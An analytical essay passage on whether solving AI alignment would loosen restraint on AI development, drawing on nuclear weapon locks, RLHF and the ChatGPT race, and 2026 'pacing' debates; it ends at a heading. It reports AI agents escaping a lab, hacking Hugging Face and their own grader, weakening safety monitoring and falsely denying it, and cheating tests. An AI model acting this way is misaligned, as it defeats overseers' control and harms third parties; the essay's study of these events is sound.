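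Concern about control seems to have influenced which weapons went to Europe and where they were placed more than how many were sent. Kennedy withheld weapons from Turkish strike aircraft for the time being. Allied forces would receive only the lower-yield versions of two-stage (hydrogen) weapons, and no American or allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert would carry two-stage weapons.

On balance, the locks mainly made an existing and already promised deployment safer. If the deployment had depended on them, the administration would have waited for them, and generals who wanted more nuclear weapons in Europe would have had a reason to welcome them. The United States also put large numbers of nuclear missiles without locks on submarines because it trusted the crews, so a lock was only one way for leaders to become comfortable with a weapon.

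Even if the locks caused the entire increase in weapons, they could still have reduced the total danger. If each weapon carries the same small risk of unauthorised use, an increase from 500 to 1,580 weapons raises the total risk unless the risk per weapon falls by more than 68%. For the doubling of all American weapons in Europe, the locks would have to cut the risk per weapon by more than half. Wiesner's judgement that they would be "probably decisive" against deranged individuals suggests a larger cut than that for one kind of misuse. The locks could not prevent an authorised nuclear war, which more weapons near the front may have made more likely.

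### Giving locks to rivals

A country also has an interest in the safety of its enemies' weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so in the early 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about the locks, hoping it would adopt something similar. The United States has been more reluctant since. It turned down a Chinese request for help with locks in the 1990s. After the September 2001 attacks, it gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard nuclear sites, but not its own lock technology. American officials worried about legal limits on nuclear assistance and about revealing how their weapons worked, while Pakistanis suspected that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their arsenal.

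The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines such efforts in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that a shared interest in safety is often not enough, and that the outcome depends partly on how complicated the technology is. A rival can copy a simple lock once it knows the basic idea. For more advanced safety systems, engineers have to pass on know-how by working together, which takes trust and risks revealing secrets about weapon design. Promises about control are easier to exchange than hardware. In 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

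One objection to sharing lock technology is that it could encourage deployment. A new nuclear state that fears theft or a rogue officer may store its warheads separately from its missiles. Separate storage is slow but fairly safe, like the American practice of having a custodian keep the arming plug. With reliable locks, the same state could put assembled weapons on alert near a border, where they would be more exposed to attack and quicker to use in a crisis. Other governments might also be less afraid to build nuclear weapons if they expected help making them safe.

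The strength of this objection depends on what the recipient would do without help. A state that is determined to deploy its weapons resembles the reckless firm in the earlier table, and locks make it safer. A state that keeps its warheads in storage because it fears losing control of them resembles the cautious firm, and locks could remove its reason for caution. The United States in 1962 was closer to the reckless firm, since it sent the warheads before the locks, so it is a poor guide to how a more cautious state would respond.

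### Locks and obedient AI

With both nuclear weapons and AI, leaders have to trust that a powerful technology will do what they order and nothing else. Worries about control affected what Kennedy's administration was willing to field: it paused weapon deliveries over concerns about custody and kept the most destructive weapons off alert aircraft. Armed forces face a version of this always/never problem with AI weapons too, and have written rules about testing and human control to address it.

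But a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Generals like Lemnitzer saw it as a burden because it might stop the weapon from working when they needed it. The locks had a modest effect on deployment, but intent alignment may have a larger one because it would make an AI more useful as well as less frightening.

An unlocked bomb also has no aims of its own, so guards can reduce the risk of theft, misuse or accident without any change to the bomb. This helps explain why the United States could tolerate unlocked weapons for so long. A misaligned AI could work against its guards, so better guarding may be a much weaker substitute for alignment than for locks. Leaders who understood this might hold back more than nuclear planners did, and solving alignment could then remove more restraint.

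Finally, a permissive action link separates authorised users from everyone else, which intent alignment does not do. A colonel who seized a locked bomb in 1964 would have had trouble using it, but an intent-aligned AI would obey a colonel who seized it, because he would have become its operator. A control on who can give an AI orders would be a closer equivalent of a nuclear lock, and developers could solve intent alignment without having one.

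## How training chatbots to follow instructions affected competition

Training an AI to follow instructions also makes it more useful, unlike putting a lock on a nuclear weapon. In 2022 OpenAI built ChatGPT using a training method that its safety researchers had helped develop to make AI do what people want. ChatGPT set off a commercial race among Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. People in AI safety have argued since then about how much of that race their research caused.

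### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020, to predict how text continues, which is different from doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more story assignments, presumably because lists of story assignments are common on web pages.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, retrained GPT-3 with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They named the result InstructGPT. The training had four parts:

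1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This part used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from.
3. **A reward model.** A second model learned from these rankings to give each answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%.
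4. **Further training.** The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the version trained on demonstrations. Without it, the model might have drifted toward strange answers that scored well but that people would dislike.

Ouyang and colleagues then had contractors compare the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the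 time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Turning GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. This extra training initially made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training recovered much of the loss. The safety tax was negative for customers, who got a better product for little extra computing. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

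The study measured the preferences of about 40 contractors, who had to guess what each customer wanted. They agreed about 73% of the time, and nearly all the prompts were in English. The test prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were similar for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and when contractors who had produced none of the training data did the rating.

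InstructGPT was also intent-aligned in the narrow sense that it tended to do what users asked. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### ChatGPT and the code red at Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to OpenAI (2022), it was trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, plus conversations in which human trainers played both user and assistant. The underlying model had finished training early that year. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT answered that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT still gave plausible but wrong answers, and that it was too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers.

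Anyone could try ChatGPT for free. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and said they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

In December 2022, the *New York Times* reporters Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Chief executive Sundar Pichai changed the work of numerous groups, and Google reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase himself but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not deny that the code red had happened. The pressure grew when Samsung reportedly considered replacing Google Search with Microsoft's Bing on its mobile devices, which put a $3-billion-a-year contract at risk.

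Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could compete with ChatGPT, but had not released it to the public. Grant and Metz give commercial reasons for this caution. Chatbots mix fact with fiction and can produce hate speech, which could damage Google's brand. They also give people less reason to click on adverts, the source of more than 80% of the company's revenue. Entrepreneur reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told employees the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk".

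These risks remained in December 2022. LaMDA was presumably about as reliable as it had been a month earlier, but Google now had much more to lose by waiting. OpenAI's progress in making a chatbot follow instructions therefore pushed Google to move faster, even though its own chatbot had not improved.

### The dispute over RLHF

Some people in AI safety blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for increasing competition. One critic argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, largely by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

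Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021 and co-authored the InstructGPT paper, defended the research in 2023. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily try, at a time when few of them had noticed how much language models had improved. He expected that they would have noticed before long anyway, and that a ChatGPT trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

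In the InstructGPT study, contractors preferred the full method's outputs about 73% of the time over those of a model trained only on demonstrations, which suggests that the later steps made a real difference. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was trained on demonstrations and highly rated answers, while its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. Christiano considered the improvement modest.

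But average quality may be the wrong measure, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers. Christiano's critic pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. The critic guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and thought the result was not commercially viable. Another participant replied that Sydney seemed badly trained even compared with models trained only to imitate examples.

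Christiano and his critic disagreed less than they first appeared to. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%. Christiano found that plausible and guessed that the extra money would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. He put the total effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, while the critic put it at eight to sixteen. Christiano guessed that all his own work on RLHF and early language models had an effect of a few days. These are rough guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but even the highest is only about four months. The critic also worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race and made regulation harder, effects that an estimate in weeks doesn't measure.

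Christiano saw several benefits for safety. Researchers need to get a basic method working before they can study how it fails. More ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, also use many of the same components. He also thought keeping AI unhelpful would be a bad way to slow its development, because people would underestimate it for longer and then face a more abrupt change. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code to keep taxes painful and unpopular.

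Others objected that RLHF hides problems by teaching a model to give answers that merely look good. Christiano accepted that this can happen but argued that RLHF also makes it easier to produce and study realistic examples of the problem. He thought the better argument against his work was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued in 2024 that no kind of technical safety work is certain to help humanity, because the outcome depends on who receives an idea and what they do with it. AI companies use any improvement in obedience almost immediately. It lets them sell products sooner and improves their internal tools, because the AI does what customers and developers want. An obedient AI can also help its user build a dangerous one. Critch noted that this had once sounded like science fiction, but developers now routinely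 used AI coding assistants.

Critch didn't conclude that researchers should stop or that companies should release less. He was glad that OpenAI had quickly released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the first ChatGPT model, to the public, because it helped people understand what was coming. One reader replied that work on obedience could still be good on average if AI with badly specified goals is much more dangerous than AI that obeys the wrong people. That may be true, but it depends on how the two dangers compare, and Critch's point was that calling their work safety research doesn't excuse researchers from making that comparison.

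### Would ChatGPT have come soon anyway?

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, already had a similar product. It finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out, according to *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (Perrigo, 2024). Chief executive Dario Amodei decided not to release it, partly to avoid triggering a race. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after the race had begun. In 2026 NDTV quoted Amodei's estimate that "probably the world gained a few months" from the decision, which he thought had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

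Since Claude and LaMDA both existed, the world probably would not have waited many years for a popular chatbot. But Claude is weak evidence that RLHF would have arrived without the safety researchers at OpenAI. Amodei had been Christiano's manager there, and had persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first RLHF project instead of simulating it. If that team had never developed the method, Anthropic might not have had it either. LaMDA shows that a company could build a good chatbot without RLHF, at least in early 2022, but not that it would have been willing to release one.

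The delay also depended on every capable company holding back. Google and Anthropic both had a chatbot and reasons to wait, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT was enough to make them reconsider. The speed-up that followed also had some benefits for safety. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to possible catastrophic risks, and Amodei testified about them to the US Senate in July 2023.

RLHF sped up competition by making chatbots more useful. The episode is therefore good evidence about how unreliable products slow competition, but very little evidence about what happens when a solution to alignment removes leaders' fear of losing control. Google was worried about its brand and its advertising. Amodei was concerned about safety, but he feared that a race would leave too little time for it, and he released Claude because a rival had moved first.

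### Reliability after ChatGPT

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that partial progress on alignment can be dangerous. Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes more useful and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, even though it is still not trustworthy. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". ChatGPT fits the description fairly well, since it was useful enough to attract 100 million people while it still regularly made things up.

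Chatbots have kept spreading despite their mistakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reports that 900 million people regularly used Google's Gemini chatbot by May 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. In December 2025, OpenAI declared a code red over Gemini. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a forthcoming model beat Google's latest in internal tests, but that the experience of using ChatGPT still needed major improvements. By then every leading company could train a chatbot to follow instructions, so this ability no longer set any of them apart. The Inquirer attributes much of Google's recovery to building AI into products that people already used.

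Reliability probably matters more for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, than for chatbots. A user can read a chatbot's answer and ignore it, but an agent's early mistake can spoil the rest of the task. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a failure at any step ruins it. A person would charge $100 to do the task, and using an agent costs $10. The business can pay $20 to have someone check the agent's result and, if it is wrong, pay the person $100 to redo it. If nobody checks, a failure costs the business $1,000.

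| Reliability of each step | Chance that the whole task succeeds | Average cost with checking | Average cost without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | $94 | $646 |
| 99.5% | 78% | $52 | $232 |
| 99.9% | 95% | $35 | $59 |

Even the worst agent is slightly cheaper than the person when its work is checked, but only the best one is worth using without checking. This may help explain why AI spread early in programming, where automatic tests catch many errors. In work where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice, a small gain in reliability could suddenly make agents worth adopting, which would give the companies that sell them more reason to race.

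Developers can get some of that gain without alignment research, because they no longer rely on human ratings as heavily as OpenAI did in 2022. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that Anthropic trained Claude to follow a set of written principles, an approach it calls constitutional AI. Since then, developers have also made heavy use of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers and programs that must pass tests. This training rewards an AI for a correct result, whether or not a person would approve of how it got there. It can make an agent much better at finishing tasks without making it more faithful to what its user wants, and the agent may even learn to cheat on the tests. Holding back alignment research would therefore probably slow AI products less now than it would have in 2022.

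## Whether fear of misalignment slows AI companies

Google and Anthropic held back chatbots in 2022 for several reasons, and fear of losing control was at most one of them. A more direct test came in 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that they might lose control of their systems and that development should slow down. Such statements are easy to make, so they are better evidence of what leaders fear, or want others to think they fear, than of what they will do. Delayed training runs and withheld models are better evidence of restraint.

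### From the 2023 pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI the same year. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense at the time because nobody could have used it well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers had little misbehaviour to study.

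By 2026 the companies were using AI for much of their own research. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. It warned that rare cases of misalignment could multiply as models built their successors, until humans lost control. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would mainly change who was in front. Tom's Hardware remarked that Anthropic was talking about a pause while teaching its AI to build itself.

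In late July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary but, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

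The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 a day later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. The signatories gave loss of control as a reason, warning that capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Several people who direct frontier research were therefore willing to say they feared losing control. The signatures don't show what share of employees agreed, because those who disagreed had no list to sign.

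Many of them also doubted that fear of misalignment would make any company slow down alone. The statement describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

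### The chief executives' agreement in September

A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed a serious incident. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that two OpenAI test models escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system. That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei later described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded their work.

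This incident was one of two reasons Amodei gave in September for changing his mind about speed. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Companies could keep training models under his proposal, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

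*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals backed Dario Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

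The executives also had political reasons to say this. The US midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others.

Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would protect their position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation in June, when Amodei proposed that the government be able to block the release of unsafe models. In September he also asked for government help with forms of coordination that might otherwise be illegal. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everyone, protected by an antitrust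 waiver. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

Gomez's objection is a good reason to keep companies from writing their own rules, but it is weak evidence about whether they are afraid. An executive can fear a catastrophe and also profit from a law that burdens smaller competitors. Sacks proposed a fairer test of sincerity, which is whether a company will slow down alone, because it would give up some of its lead and get no protection in return. The test is too strict in one respect, because a company that refuses may be sincere but believe that its rivals would overtake it.

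### What companies delayed or withheld

Companies did hold back several AI systems in 2026, though seldom mainly because they feared losing control of them.

Anthropic decided in the spring that Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful to release to the public. The model was extremely good at finding weaknesses in software. Under Project Glasswing, it found more than ten thousand serious ones in a few weeks for defenders to fix. The danger was that hackers would use it too. Intent alignment would not have removed this reason for caution, because the company was worried about the model faithfully doing what a hacker wanted.

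The restriction also did not apply to Anthropic itself, which was using Mythos Preview to speed up AI research. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller. Limiting a model's release can reduce misuse, but it does little to slow a race in which companies use their best models internally.

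Government pressure caused two further restrictions. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These cases show that the government can hold back a model regardless of the company's own fears.

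In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This may have been a real sacrifice, but it delayed a way of raising money rather than a model.

The clearest case of a company slowing its own development came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted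 the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to other projects, including alignment.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) presented both measures as an example that other companies might or might not follow.

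| What the company held back | When | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Misuse |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models | June 2026 | Government order |
| Wide release of GPT-5.6 | Summer 2026 | Government request |
| OpenAI's sale of shares to the public | September 2026 | Time for safety work |
| Pretraining of the next Claude model | November 2026 | Theft of the model, and misalignment |
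| Use of new Claude models in AI research for 14 days | From November 2026 | Loss of control through self-improvement |

Only the last two rows describe a company slowing its own research partly because it feared losing control. Even the six-week delay was partly motivated by fear of theft, which solving intent alignment would not remove because an obedient model would still be worth stealing.

Outsiders also had trouble telling whether the delay was real. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would not have slowed the company. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public promise. Moving 100 specialists is harder to explain as ordinary scheduling, and the evaluators who now work inside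 Anthropic may be able to check whether the delay was real.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, citing Reuters. One day's price is weak evidence, particularly as the shares had just fallen below their initial offering price. But the rise does not suggest that investors expected Anthropic to lose its place in the race because of the delay.

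### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about the race, but six weeks is less substantial relative to the time safety research needs. In September he had hoped pacing would gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of the waiting period using a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They estimated that a 14-day wait after each new AI model would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the low end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using their previous best model during the wait,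 and that model is only slightly weaker.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure because Häggström generously assumed that all progress stops during each wait.

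Häggström compared the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the sensible thing is to stop the car, and said Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to about 85. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was more welcoming but also wanted much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wanted companies to pause AI research soon and governments to seek an international deal. Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

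He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise appears sincere, but it leaves the judgement to a company with a great deal to lose by stopping. Firm rules made in advance could limit that discretion, and AI companies have written scaling policies for this purpose, which require stronger safeguards for stronger models. Anthropic has found it difficult to keep such rules fixed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the company's compliance work is likely to go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while the list misses some of the largest risks. He saw companies' ability to change voluntary policies as an advantage. That flexibility is reasonable when the dangers are uncertain, but a rule that a company can rewrite does not constrain it much when competition gets harder.

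In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, but it did not stop developing AI. Later that month Amodei announced a delay in pretraining, saying the company had required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. That is close to what a scaling policy should produce, but the company itself chose how long the delay would be.

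### Faster progress while companies discussed slowing down

AI progress sped up after the summer of 2026, whereas fear might have slowed it if fear were a strong restraint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with 50% success, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length had been doubling about every seven months, then every four, and by November about every 3.6.

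OpenAI also estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. At METR's doubling rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. Those percentages give a rough idea of the progress a company would lose if it stopped development entirely for that long, which Anthropic did not do.

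Fear of misalignment may have had some effect despite the acceleration. Altman pointed out that monitoring and safety cases (detailed arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs, so companies might have moved even faster without them. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post said, without giving evidence, that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about six weeks in the autumn. But any such restraint was much weaker than the boost companies got from using AI in their research.

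They also had not agreed on what to slow down. Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the history of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He made the concrete proposal that companies commit not to go below a common limit on this loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough.

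Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed shared measures but noted that loss reflects only the first stage of training. Companies later use reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code and solve scientific problems, and the loss does not capture these gains. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) added in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game the measure, but still thought a limit would be better than nothing. Rivals made progress by publishing such sensitive data, but in early December they were still discussing how to measure a speed limit, and none was in force.

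### Incidents and the limits of reassurance

Companies had growing evidence that their systems could misbehave. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents, most of them from May or June. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. In two cases that OpenAI described later in October, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

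OpenAI responded mainly with more oversight. Altman promised to give outside evaluators the same access Anthropic had offered, and in November OpenAI announced agreements for METR and three other groups to work inside the company. This oversight should make the next problem easier to notice, but it does not require OpenAI to develop AI more slowly. The company also released new flagship models in November.

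The incidents help explain why executives began to talk about pacing when they did. They had warned about misaligned AI for years, but the Hugging Face attack gave them a real example, with victims, at a leading company. Amodei asked every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. Fear of losing control may grow after visible failures and fade after a period without any, even if the danger changes little.

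METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October, shows why a quiet period might mean little. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

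That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, because a weak model may be harmless even if it is poorly aligned, but a stronger one is less likely to be. By METR's own measurements, capability was improving faster than before. A company that followed the evidence would therefore become more cautious with each new model unless its alignment methods also improved. It would become less cautious if it took the absence of a catastrophe as proof that those methods worked.

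### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments about how they manage risk. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

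The accord does not limit the speed of development, so Gan's model predicts no slowdown from it. A company can hire an auditor and still train its next model as fast as before. The administration had long favoured light regulation to keep American companies ahead of China, and it showed no wish to slow them down. Auditors could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce, because companies are unlikely to accept one unless they can check that their rivals are complying.

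### Why a frightened company may keep going

Anthropic's behaviour makes more sense if its leaders fear their rivals' AI as well as their own. One of StanislavKrym's readers illustrated this with a hypothetical in which a good outcome has an 80% chance if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a less careful company does. The risk is frightening in both cases, but if Anthropic alone stopped, it would only make the worse case more likely.

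The argument depends on how others would react. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first if it continues, which makes the overall chance of a good outcome 67%, compared with 60% if it drops out. Suppose also that a slowdown by all the companies would raise the chance to 90%. Stopping alone is then the better choice if it has more than about a 22% chance of persuading the others to slow down. Partly for this reason, Häggström supports stopping alone, a position its supporters call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He also thinks that a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's leaders apparently think that stopping alone would persuade too few people, though they would lose the most by concluding otherwise.

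On this view, fear of losing control gives a company one reason to slow down and another to race. If every company used a reliable alignment method, both reasons would disappear. Anthropic, for example, would have less reason to hold back its own models or to stay ahead of careless rivals. If only Anthropic had the method, it would have more reason to stay ahead, because the difference between its AI and everyone else's would be larger.

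The companies' conduct fits the suspicion that they ask for collective restraint largely because they will not slow down much alone. Amodei wanted a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, but committed Anthropic to only 14. By Gould and Bostock's estimates, the 14-day wait would gain less than a third of the delay that a 60-day legal wait would. Asking for a common rule is not hypocritical, since each company would lose less of its position in a shared slowdown, which would also do more good. But the restraint they describe therefore depends mostly on agreements and laws that do not exist yet.

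Fear of misalignment therefore seems to restrain AI companies only weakly at the end of 2026. It can account for a few weeks of delay at one company, in a year when AI progress there roughly doubled in speed. If somebody solved intent alignment tomorrow, companies would be only slightly less cautious than they are now. The political effect could be larger. Amodei's main case for pacing is that researchers need time to learn how to align AI, and many of the employees who signed the July statement were worried about systems nobody could control. An alignment breakthrough would remove much of that case before any government had acted on it by limiting the pace of AI development. Supporters of pacing would have to rely on concerns about misuse, economic disruption and the need for public debate. Amodei also mentions these, but they have so far slowed companies' own research even less than fear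 of misalignment has.

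## Whether unreliability keeps AI out of weapons

Even armed forces that don't worry about superintelligence have a practical reason to distrust AI, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill the soldiers who rely on it. If this distrust keeps AI out of weapons, making AI reliably obedient would remove an obstacle to military use. The United States has a written rule setting out what an autonomous weapon must do before troops may use it. In 2026 its defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also had a dispute with Anthropic over whether current models were good enough.

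### What the American rule requires

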